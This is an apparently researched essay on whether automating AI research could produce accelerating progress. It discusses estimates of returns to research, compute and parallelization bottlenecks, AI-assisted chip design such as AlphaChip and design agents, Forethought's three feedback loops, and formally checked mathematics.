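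An episode at OpenAI in August suggests that its researchers have more experiments in mind than chips to run them on. In the week after the company restricted work on Astra for security reasons, the chips allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) fell by 59.2 per cent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the drop. If ideas or code had been the main limit, more of those chips would probably have stood idle.

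A rough calculation combines these effects. Anthropic's index puts about 26 per cent of the work at the "leads" level, about 65 per cent at "collaborates" and the rest below. Suppose people now spend a tenth as much time as before on the work Claude leads, half as much on the work where it collaborates and the same amount on the rest (these fractions are invented). The work would then take about 44 per cent of the human time it once did, which is equivalent to having nearly 2.3 times as much human labour. In the model by METR's Thomas Kwa, where computing power limits the benefit of extra labour, this would raise research output by only about 9 to 33 per cent if the supply of chips stayed the same. So Claude could lead a quarter of the research and help with most of the rest without coming close to doubling the pace of research.

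Kwa's assumptions could be too pessimistic, and measuring progress directly would be better. Staff surveys are a common but poor substitute. Anthropic used one in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the report on automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey was small, its questions weren't detailed enough, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

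Chan and colleagues suggest 14 measures that could replace or supplement surveys. One is an experiment that compares people alone, AI alone and mixed teams on the same research tasks. If AI alone did better than the mixed teams, the people would be adding nothing on those tasks. Another measure is how much less computing power companies need each year to reach a given level of performance. This tracks progress, so it would not rise just because agents wrote more code. But it could rise because a company had hired more researchers or bought more chips for experiments, and Anthropic's headcount grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. Working out how much of any acceleration was due to AI would require separating its effect from these other causes.

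## AI research: whether the feedback sustains itself

Suppose AI takes over the rest of AI research, including the choice of what to study, while the company's stock of chips stays the same. In this "software loop", better algorithms let those chips run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that the loop could plausibly make AI progress faster and faster without new hardware. But good algorithms also get harder to find, so whether progress accelerates depends on which effect is stronger.

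### Four rounds of the loop

Suppose a company's chips can run 1,000 AI researchers, who take a year to double the efficiency of its algorithms. The same chips can then run 2,000. In the similar example that illustrated Karnofsky's argument for PASTA, every doubling took the same amount of work, so the second took only six months. In practice, the second doubling will probably take more work than the first.

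The returns to research, *r*, are the number of times a technology's efficiency doubles when the total research done on it so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before, which is 1.64 times as much if *r* is 1.4 and 2.69 times as much if *r* is 0.7.

| Round | AI researchers | Researcher-years needed if *r* = 1.4 | Time | Researcher-years needed if *r* = 0.7 | Time |
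| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 12 months | 1,000 | 12 months |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1,640 | 10 months | 2,690 | 16 months |
| 3 | 4,000 | 2,690 | 8 months | 7,250 | 22 months |
| 4 | 8,000 | 4,420 | 7 months | 19,500 | 29 months |

The number of researchers doubles every round. If *r* is 1.4, the work each round requires less than doubles, so the rounds get shorter, and even an endless series of them would take less than six years. If *r* is 0.7, the work more than doubles and the rounds get longer. If *r* is exactly 1, every round takes a year.

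A loop with returns below 1 can still make a big difference. With *r* at 0.7, the loop would complete the same four doublings, a sixteenfold improvement, in less than seven years, even though progress would be slowing down the whole time. A fixed team of 1,000 human researchers would need about 30 years.

### How good are the estimates of *r*?

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimated *r* for chess engines, computer vision and several other kinds of software by comparing their progress with the research effort behind it. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) extended the work to language models. The most recent estimate is in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI that also collects some of the earlier figures.

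| Software | Estimate of *r* | Range | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess engine (Stockfish) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | not stated | 0.82–2.42 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning | not stated | 0.46–3.67 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Solvers for logic problems | not stated | 1.28–6.90 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Linear programming | not stated | 0.25–3.10 | Erdil and colleagues |
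| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| AI models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |

Most of the ranges include 1, so they can't tell us whether the loop would speed up or fade. (They are mostly 90 per cent intervals. The ones for chess and for Tadepalli's estimate are 95 per cent.)

Chess has the best data, but Erdil and colleagues call even that evidence weak. They found a statistically significant link between effort and progress, but could not correct for the effect of progress on effort, as might happen if a fast-improving chess engine attracted more programmers. Generalizing from a program with one fixed goal to the whole of AI research is also a big step.

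For language models, Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting papers on language processing. This misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in modern language models, which owe a lot to work on computer vision. They also had only an average rate of improvement, so they had to assume steady progress. Their alternative measure of effort, based on OpenAI's staff and spending on computing power, implies an *r* of just under 1, about half the estimate for language models based on papers.

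For *r*, "efficiency" should mean how many AI researchers a chip can run, but most estimates use the computing power needed to train a model. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), nobody knows whether the two measures give similar returns. Tadepalli therefore relies mainly on the computing power needed to run a model that reaches a given score on graduate-level science questions. That requirement has fallen by a factor of about three a year, but his data cover only a few openly available models over a short period, so he averages the result with three estimates from training.

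Researchers disagree about how fast AI algorithms are improving. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite estimates that range from 1.5 to 10 times a year, partly because some cover only one stage of training and others cover the whole process. If research inputs triple every year, as they assume, the lowest estimate gives an *r* of about 0.4 and the highest about 2.1. No one can say with confidence whether the true value is above or below 1.

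### Experiments need computing power

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. In 2025, researchers at Epoch AI argued that this could stop the loop early. They claimed that if the elasticity of substitution in AI research were 0.7, as estimated for labour and capital in US manufacturing, the loop would stop before efficiency had improved tenfold.

Davidson tried to reconstruct the argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He assumes that research labour and computing power are equally important and asks how much faster progress could get if the labour became unlimited while the chips stayed the same. The answer is

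2^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. (This is Jones and Tonetti's formula for infinitely productive tasks, with a share of one half.)

| Elasticity | Greatest possible speed-up of AI progress |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | about 100 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 | no limit |

Near the ceiling, extra researchers would hardly help, and progress would slow again as ideas got harder to find. The economic estimates Davidson had heard of range from about 0.45 to 0.87, so they all imply some ceiling.

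Davidson thinks these estimates are weak evidence about AI research. They usually come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas the feedback loop would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also account for extra workers but not for cleverer or faster ones. Economists tend to find higher elasticities over longer periods, perhaps because firms reorganise around whatever has become plentiful. Fast AI researchers might reorganise in days or weeks. Davidson also finds the implied ceilings on progress hard to believe. An elasticity of 0.7 implies that trillions of superintelligent researchers, free to redesign every experiment and stop the unpromising ones early, would make AI progress only about five times as fast.

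His best argument is that the scarce input is experiments, not chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Ho and Whitfill guess that computing power has a weight of two-thirds in AI research and labour one-third. With those weights, if the number of experiments is fixed, doubling the AI researchers raises total research effort by only 26 per cent. The effective returns then fall to a third of the estimates, which would cut their figure for language models from 1.89 to 0.63. But if better algorithms also double the number of experiments, research effort doubles and the figure stays at 1.89.

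A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs show what works. Davidson replies that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though the world could run fewer and fewer experiments of that size, because the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of chips. This is a fair point, but the supply of chips was growing the whole time, so the decade doesn't show what would happen if that growth stopped.

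Some evidence supports the sceptic. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago's XLab found, roughly, that the algorithms that help large models most also take the most computing power to find and validate (*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*). Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity for AI companies directly in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* In their main model, labour and computing power replace each other easily, but when they allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, the elasticity came out near zero. They had little data, particularly on wages and research computing, so neither result settles the matter.

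Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which new algorithms help only companies that also have the chips for larger training runs. A company with a fixed stock of chips would then gain little from even many excellent new algorithms. However, researchers may have concentrated on algorithms for large runs because their companies kept buying more chips. If chips were scarce, they might look for algorithms that don't need larger runs.

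Davidson thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1, which would let the loop run through its early stages but might stop it later. He puts the chance of a software explosion at 10 to 40 per cent, defining it as at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute in under a year without more hardware. The low end of that range is not far from the sceptics' position.

### Too many researchers at once

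In the table of four rounds, 2,000 researchers work exactly twice as fast as 1,000. In reality some of them would repeat each other's work. The exponent λ allows for this duplication, which delays the explosion but doesn't prevent it. Suppose *r* is still 1.4 but λ is 0.5, so that doubling the researchers speeds up progress by only 41 per cent. The rounds then last 12, 11, 10 and 9 months, and the endless series takes over ten years instead of less than six.

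Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, thinks the problem is worse than this. The standard formula implies that adding enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. His counterexample is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, usually several times over. A project can use only a limited number of researchers at any moment, and raising that limit also takes research.

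In AI research the limit has two causes. Some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs but don't shorten any of them. And a million AI researchers are useful only if they can divide up the work, learn from each other's results and combine what they produce. Trammell calls whatever helps with this "parallelization technology", and gives Anthropic's teams of AI agents as an example.

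The effect on the loop depends on how fast that technology improves. If it keeps up with the growing number of AI researchers, the loop is unaffected. If it improves more slowly than that but still faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research might raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it. We can't infer which of these to expect from a historical *r* above 1, because in the past there were rarely enough researchers for the limit to matter.

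AI researchers should be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without any training. Trammell accepts this and expects a large jump when machines replace people, but there would still be a limit, though a higher one. He adds that each AI researcher could get cleverer and that presumably none would leave to start a competitor. For now, their similarity is a disadvantage, just as a hundred copies of Einstein might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Bohr did.

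Hardly anyone has studied how quickly the limit rises. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents stop helping. This experiment would be fairly cheap by the field's standards, and we would learn more from it than from another estimate of *r* based on old data.

### When some tasks stay human

The feedback loop described so far starts from full automation. Tadepalli asks what happens if people keep a shrinking part of the work. In his model, progress keeps accelerating only if two conditions hold.

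The AI researchers have to multiply fast enough, which is the condition that *r* exceeds 1. The share of tasks that only people can do also has to shrink fast enough. Otherwise those tasks hold everything up, however many AI researchers there are. With *h* as the human share and σ as the elasticity of substitution between tasks, research can never exceed

(1 / *h*)^(1 / (1 − σ))

times what the people could do alone. At Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61, a human share of one-tenth allows a gain of up to about 370 times. That is a lot, but the loop would stall there unless the share kept falling. If the elasticity were zero, the limit would be ten times.

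Automating more tasks isn't enough by itself to sustain the feedback. If AI could do every task but the algorithms never got more efficient, a company would have to spread the same number of automated researchers over more work.

To estimate how fast the human share is shrinking, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon. He assumes AI can do every research task up to that length and none beyond it, and that METR's 96 tasks show how research work divides between short and long tasks. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that people still do. He counts only the part of the horizon's growth that comes from better software. He estimates returns of 3.45, above the threshold of 1 needed for the feedback to sustain itself, but his 95 per cent interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

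This suggests that human tasks may not slow the feedback loop for long, if length is a good measure of how hard a task is to automate. I doubt that length is a good measure. A research director might take ten minutes to decide to cancel a project. Judged by length, AI should have taken over that decision long ago, yet people at OpenAI still set the priorities. Some of the last tasks left to people may be short ones that depend on judgment.

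When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 per cent of cases, though he warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. His model also leaves out the chips needed for experiments, so it probably makes the feedback look easier to sustain than it is. More usefully, efficiency was the weaker condition in 80 per cent of cases. Better measurements of how quickly AI gets cheaper to run would remove nearly half the uncertainty in his model.

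### Is the loop strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR, asked in September 2026 whether the loop could already sustain itself. They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and multiply three numbers:

- The returns to research, *r*, which they set at 1.
- The number of index points that AI gains as algorithms improve, which they set at 6.5 for each unit of growth in the logarithm of efficiency. A doubling of efficiency is then worth about 4.5 points.
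- The rise in research effort that each extra point brings.

Progress sustains itself if the product is above 1, so each point on the index has to raise research effort by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so it would have had to raise Anthropic's research effort 15 per cent above its level with the older model.

Almost nobody has measured this directly, and Cunningham and colleagues could only make a rough calculation. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI gave engineers no clear speed-up. Opus 4.8 was 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, compounded.

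That puts the product at about 0.56, so the loop was a little over half as strong as it needed to be. The fourfold figure comes from a survey of the company's own staff and is very likely too high, which would make the true product lower. The loop is weaker still because research also depends on chips, which don't become more productive just because the engineers do.

But the result is less secure than it looks. If algorithms were improving tenfold a year instead of threefold, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall from 15 to about 7 per cent, so 9 per cent would be enough. The effect of each point has also been rising, as a better coding agent now helps AI researchers much more than a better chatbot did in 2020. Judgment has improved somewhat too. In tests that compared Claude with human researchers on research decisions, Claude won 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up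 from 50 per cent for the models of 2025. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop wasn't sustaining itself yet but could in the near future.

They also expect AI to be more useful for some parts of the work than others, which could cause growth spurts. For example, training a model might involve two processes that each use half of the computing power, with AI good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computing needs to zero, the total would only halve. Likewise, a program that already uses 50 per cent of its chips' capacity can improve only twofold. A few months of very fast progress would therefore be weak evidence of a lasting explosion.

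Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, has a similar threshold, which he calls the recursive reproduction number. It works much like the reproduction number of a disease, which tells us whether each case leads to more than one new case. Here the question is whether each improvement in AI's research ability leads to a larger one in the next generation:

reproduction number = (gain in research productivity × share of the gain that survives) / rate at which research gets harder

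Much of the potential gain may never reach the next model, because somebody has to check, train and release it. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the gain is 3, half of it survives and research gets harder at a rate of 2, which gives 3 × 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75. Later, 88 per cent survives and the rate is 2.5, so the result rises to 1.06. It then falls below 1 again as research keeps getting harder. At Anthropic, where human review was holding up AI-written code in 2026, faster checking might strengthen the loop more than a more capable model would.

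Burtsev draws several conclusions that are easy to miss:

- Fast progress doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. A company can speed up by buying chips and hiring people, and the reproduction number may not change at all.
- The number can pass 1 without anyone noticing, since the acceleration is very slow at first.
- The time it takes to develop a new model limits the speed. If every improvement leads to two over a six-month cycle, the effect can at most double every six months, however many AI researchers there are.
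- Several companies can be below 1 separately and above it together. If each of two companies had a number of 0.8 from its own work and gained another 0.3 from the other's discoveries, the pair would be at 1.1.

His scenarios also show that a loop below the threshold can matter. Without feedback, he sets human-level AI 24 years away and superintelligence 96 years away. A loop whose reproduction number never reaches 1 shortens these to 21 and 74 years, while his strongest loop brings both within five years. These dates depend on invented inputs. Nobody has measured the gain, the share that survives or the rate of hardening, so researchers can use the reproduction number to decide what to measure but can't yet make forecasts with it.

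### From better software to a changed world

Forecasts of a software explosion often skip the step from automating AI research to automating everything else. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, quote a popular version of the argument, in which robotics might take longer to solve and regulation might slow the use of AI in medicine and law, but millions of automated AI researchers would quickly remove all the remaining obstacles. In their later model, fully automating software research falls just short of producing explosive growth unless AI also does some of the work in other sectors.

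AI that is excellent at improving AI may be much worse at other things. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities needed for the feedback loop from the broad ones needed across the economy. An AI can test a faster training program thousands of times a day and get a clear result each time. It can't learn to run a hospital ward that way, and data for messy tasks may be scarce no matter how good the algorithms are. Cunningham and colleagues think runaway improvement is more likely in narrow abilities than in broad ones in the near term. It could solve old problems in mathematics and speed up computational chemistry but change messier fields very little. They also allow for spillovers, because a narrow system might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples, which would help with almost everything.

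Even broadly capable AI would need chips. The feedback loop uses a fixed stock of them to run AI researchers, and a chip running a researcher can't do accounting at the same time. More efficient algorithms ease this conflict, but they don't build anything physical. A superhuman design for a household robot still needs a factory, motors and people willing to let the robot into their homes, and a new drug still needs patients for its trials.

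Burtsev gives an example of how a lack of hardware could keep AI companies from using systems they can already design. He supposes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as human-level AI and that capacity grows at 25 per cent a year. With no capacity to spare at the start, reaching the required level would take roughly 20 years, even if the software were ready much sooner. But his growth rate is very low by recent standards. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and at that rate a hundredfold increase takes less than four years.

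Politics could slow things down further. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. AI has also been slow to affect ordinary businesses. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that it had not changed their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. Much better AI would presumably spread faster, but these answers suggest that firms take a while to use what already exists.

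Money may be the quickest way for the feedback to extend beyond software. AI companies can earn more from better models without waiting for household robots or new drugs. Their revenue has grown roughly threefold a year, and investors pay for much of their spending anyway. If faster progress attracts more money, the companies will spend a lot of it on chips. Progress would then be limited by how fast the chip industry can design and build chips, rather than by a fixed stock of them.

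## Chip design and manufacture

Better chips could keep AI progress going after improvements in software ran out. In Davidson and colleagues' growth model, hardware research is the most powerful field to automate. Its returns are about 5, so automating a little over a fifth of it is enough for explosive growth. But hardware research covers everything from designing circuits to developing the machines that print them, and by late 2026 AI had made much more progress on circuit design than on developing those machines.

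### What the returns estimate measures

One version of the estimate compares how much computing a dollar buys with all the resources that have gone into hardware research. When the total of those resources doubled, computing per dollar doubled about five times, a 32-fold gain. Forethought adjusts this figure before applying it to AI:

- AI would replace only the thinking, which might be 60 per cent of the inputs, so the returns fall from 5 to 3.
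- Better chips let a company run more AI researchers and also train cleverer ones, which might double the returns to 6.
- Good ideas get harder to find, so the figure drops to perhaps 4.
- Experts think the current way of making chips is approaching fundamental limits, which lowers it again by an unstated amount.

Forethought still expects the result to be well above 1, but most of these steps are guesses. In the growth model, the adjustment for thinking alone would raise the share of hardware research that AI has to automate from a fifth to a third.

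Physical limits are the main reason to doubt that chips will keep improving as they have. For decades the industry made chips cheaper and faster largely by shrinking transistors, and that can't continue once their parts are a few atoms across. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that chips could improve about a hundredfold within the current approach. That is less than seven doublings, or ten years of progress at the old pace of one every 18 months. Returns to research could therefore stay high for a while and then drop sharply. Forethought thinks a millionfold improvement might be possible before chips reach Landauer's limit, the least energy that ordinary computing can use. Most of that would require new kinds of hardware, and the history of shrinking transistors is a poor guide to how hard they would be to invent.

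### Design, process and factories

A new chip starts with an architecture, which sets out what the chip should contain. Engineers describe the circuits in code, test the code and turn it into a physical layout. They then send the layout to a factory, a step called tape-out. For a leading chip, this process costs over $400 million and takes hundreds of people 18 to 36 months, according to *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026). Testing often accounts for more than half the cost, because nobody can patch a faulty circuit once the chip is made. For the most advanced chips, a set of masks, the patterns that factories use to print circuits, costs more than $30 million.

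Improving the manufacturing process and building factories are different kinds of work:

| Activity | What AI did by late 2026 | What stays physical | Length of a cycle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Designing chips | Wrote and tested circuit code, arranged layouts, ran design software | Printing and testing the chip | 18–36 months for a leading chip |
| Improving the process | Began to help with simulations and masks | Trial production, building and installing new machines | Many months, or longer if factories need new machines |
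| Building factories | Little of the physical work | Mining, construction, making equipment | Years |

There is much less evidence about AI in process research than in design. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) describes agents that simulate manufacturing processes and transistors and help prepare masks. Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, planned to make them generally available by the end of 2026, with people still approving the important steps. Good simulations could replace some trial runs, but engineers would still need to make real chips to confirm that a process works.

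A new chip design can often go straight to an existing factory, while a better machine for printing chips must first be built and installed. Forethought therefore expects chip design to speed up sooner than research at ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced of these machines.

### AlphaChip

The best-known AI system for chip design automates one task, deciding where to put the large blocks of a circuit, such as its memory. Google researchers introduced the method in *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), published it in *Nature* in 2021 and later named it AlphaChip.

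AlphaChip treats the task as a game. It starts with an empty grid and places one block at a time, and another program then fits in the small components. AlphaChip gets a score only at the end, and over many attempts it learns which placements lead to good ones. The score is a quick substitute for the quality of the finished chip:

cost = wire length + ½ × density + ½ × congestion

Density measures how tightly the components are packed and congestion how crowded the wiring is. Lower costs are better.

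The *Nature* paper claimed that AlphaChip needed less than six hours to produce layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". People would take weeks or months, according to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*. Google has used the layouts in three generations of its TPUs, the chips it uses to train and run its AI models. AlphaChip placed more of the blocks in each generation. The chip company MediaTek has also adapted AlphaChip.

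Researchers seriously dispute whether AlphaChip beats other methods. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, later revised), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues compared it with human layouts and with simulated annealing, an old method that tries random changes and mostly keeps the ones that help. Google's researchers had rejected the team's earlier tests. In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean objected that the critics had not first trained AlphaChip on other chips, had used too little computing power and had tested it on outdated manufacturing technology.

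Cheng and colleagues then repeated the tests with Google's own pre-trained model, twice the suggested amount of training and more modern technology. Annealing and the human layouts still did better overall. On a design with 532 large blocks, annealing took 10 hours on ordinary processors. AlphaChip took 189 hours, used eight graphics chips as well and got a slightly worse score. (The critics' computers ran AlphaChip at less than half the speed Google had reported, which explains only part of the gap. AlphaChip also scored slightly better than annealing on another large design.)

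The score was a poor guide to the quality of the finished layout. On one processor, the human layout scored about a third worse than AlphaChip's, yet design software estimated that the human layout would use about 5 per cent less power. An AI system that becomes very good at improving such a score may therefore not improve the chip much.

Both sides have a stake in the result. Cheng and Kahng helped write one of the programs that Google claimed to have beaten, and AlphaChip's lead authors now run a chip-design company, Ricursive Intelligence. Still, Cheng and colleagues published their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, but Google had not released all its data and code by November 2025. AlphaChip may well be useful inside Google even if it is no better than the best older methods.

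Even if Google is right, automating this one task can't speed up chip design much. If placing the blocks takes two months of a two-year project, doing it instantly makes the project only 9 per cent faster.

### Agents that design whole chips

Agents built on language models can now do a much larger part of the work. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna and colleagues at the start-up Verkor reported that their agent had turned a 219-word specification into the layout of a simple processor in 12 hours. They estimated that the processor would perform about as well as a cheap Intel processor from 2011. That comparison makes the agent's work look better than it is, because its design assumed a much newer manufacturing process than Intel's.

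The agent also made mistakes that an experienced engineer would not. It sometimes treated circuit code like software that runs line by line, and once concluded that fewer lines would make a faster circuit. When Verkor didn't set a target for instructions completed per clock cycle, the agent sometimes produced a significantly worse design.

Two months later, *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reported a much harder project. Starting from a research paper, existing software and a short brief, the agent spent 80 hours designing a circuit that runs part of a language model. This time it chose the architecture itself. Verkor tested the layout for an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, and did not make a dedicated chip. The brief told the agent not to handle errors, and Verkor had too few servers to test the complete model on anything but very short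 texts. So the 80 hours aren't comparable with the 18 to 36 months a commercial chip takes. Verkor found that human review was the main bottleneck, as Anthropic did with AI-written code.

People still set the direction in other projects too. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents did the detailed design and testing of a processor, while a person set the goals, approved the work and decided when to stop. Agents also benefit from design tools people developed. In *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2026), agents that started from a more abstract description before refining the details produced circuits that were on average 2.6 times as fast as those agents designed directly.

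Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* collects claims of large gains from companies that sell design software. Cadence says its agents cut one round of testing from five weeks to less than a day. But Synopsys claims only a twofold speed-up, and up to fivefold in select cases, for the whole path from specification to tested circuit code. All these figures come from the sellers or their customers. Gains are harder to achieve in physical layout, because the design software alone can take days or weeks to run, however fast the engineer works.

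The most important commercial example is Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI developed with the chip company Broadcom to run AI models. OpenAI says that the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months and that OpenAI's own models sped up parts of the work. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), writing in the newsletter SemiAnalysis, count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out. A custom chip usually takes 18 to 24 months to design, according to Tom's Hardware, which adds that Broadcom saves time by reusing circuits from earlier chips. Nobody outside the companies knows how much time AI saved.

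There is no sign yet that AI has solved the chip industry's costliest problem, the extra rounds of manufacturing needed when a chip's first version doesn't work. WFTV's *AI agents take on coordination work in chip development* reports that in a 2026 survey by Siemens and Wilson Research Group, only 5 per cent of respondents got a working chip without extra rounds, down from 14.4 per cent in 2024. The survey's lead researcher warned against blaming the decline on any single cause.

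Verkor predicts that teams with such agents will complete the most complex designs in three to six months. If design time fell from 24 months to four, while printing and testing the chip still took six (an invented figure), the whole cycle would shrink from 30 months to 10. This would be an enormous change for the industry, even though the cycle would be only three times faster.

### Forethought's three loops

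Forethought divides AI's effect on its own progress into three feedback loops. Two of these concern chips: the chip technology loop combines design with process research, and the chip production loop covers all the work of building and running factories.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it sustains acceleration alone | Room for improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | A trillionfold |
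| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and print chips | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

These odds apply once AI has fully automated the relevant work, and ignore regulation and other human obstacles. Forethought calls them very rough. It puts the chance of acceleration at 75 per cent for the software and chip technology loops together, and at 90 per cent for all three loops together. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one of them sustained itself would be 82.5 per cent for the first pair and 96.5 per cent for all three. Forethought's figures are lower because the loops could fail for the same reason. For example, extra computing power might not make AI much more intelligent, which would weaken both chip loops.

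The loop in which robots build more robots and factories is the surest, because it depends least on new ideas. Doubling the number of robots doubles what they can build, even if nobody invents anything, so returns start at about 1. Any improvement in the robots raises returns further, unless raw materials become too scarce. This loop is also the slowest, because a factory takes years to build even with reliable plans. Software needs a steady supply of new ideas, which get harder to find, but a company can put a good one to use within months.

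Even if acceleration is almost certain, it can therefore take a long time. World population growth sped up for most of the past 2,000 years, but the first two doublings in Forethought's figures took 1,100 and 660 years. Forethought expects AI to shorten the delays in chip production, perhaps with faster construction methods. Fully automating factories also requires much better robots, so this loop will probably be the last to start as well as the slowest.

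### Is this one field?

Chip design could reasonably count as a single field, and an AI scientist could do most of it on a computer. But designers can only use the transistors that factories can make. Making better ones takes optics, chemistry, materials science and precision engineering, and the companies involved are spread across the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the United States. The factories also depend on construction, mining and electricity supply. Cotra's term "AI production" covers this whole system, including the power plants.

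Hardware research looks powerful because of its high returns, which come from design and manufacturing together, with help from the sciences behind them. If design were a third of hardware research, automating a little over 60 per cent of design work would pass the 20 per cent threshold, but only if design alone had returns of 5 even when manufacturing stopped improving. More likely, AI designers would find many good ways to arrange existing transistors and then run short of new arrangements. To keep chips improving at their historical rate, AI would probably have to automate research in several sciences as well as chip design.

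## Mathematics

Mathematics is the closest thing to a clean test of what happens when AI automates a field, because mathematicians need no laboratory and a computer can check their proofs. Chip designers, by contrast, have to wait for a factory to make their circuits. During 2026, AI went from solving an occasional open problem to solving hundreds, with little visible effect so far outside mathematics and a few neighbouring subjects.

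### How a computer checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs in complete detail. A small program at its core accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the basic axioms or theorems it has already checked. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, an author first defines an even number as twice some whole number. The two numbers are 2*m* and 2*n*, and their sum equals 2(*m* + *n*), which fits the definition. An author who can't yet justify a step marks the gap with the word "sorry". According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026), a "sorry" count of zero means that no gaps remain.

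Anyone can run this check on a public Lean proof, so nobody has to take a company's word for the mathematics, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. But Lean checks only what the author wrote. If the author had mistakenly defined an even number as three times a whole number, the same proof would still pass, as a correct proof about multiples of three. People therefore have to check that the formal statement means what the paper claims. In OpenAI's October release the two sometimes didn't match, according to *« De la pure folie »* (2026).

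Until very recently, writing formal proofs was "excruciatingly tedious" (Cook, 2026, *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*). AI has removed much of that work. Reliable checking also helps AI learn mathematics, because a model can practise on problems whose answers are clearly right or wrong.

### Known answers and open problems

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a collection of hard mathematics problems with definite answers that a program can check. Its hardest level, Tier 4, has research-level problems. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5 per cent of it. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved before, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. It had meanwhile corrected errors in 42 per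 cent of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43, but those changes are much too small to explain the rise.

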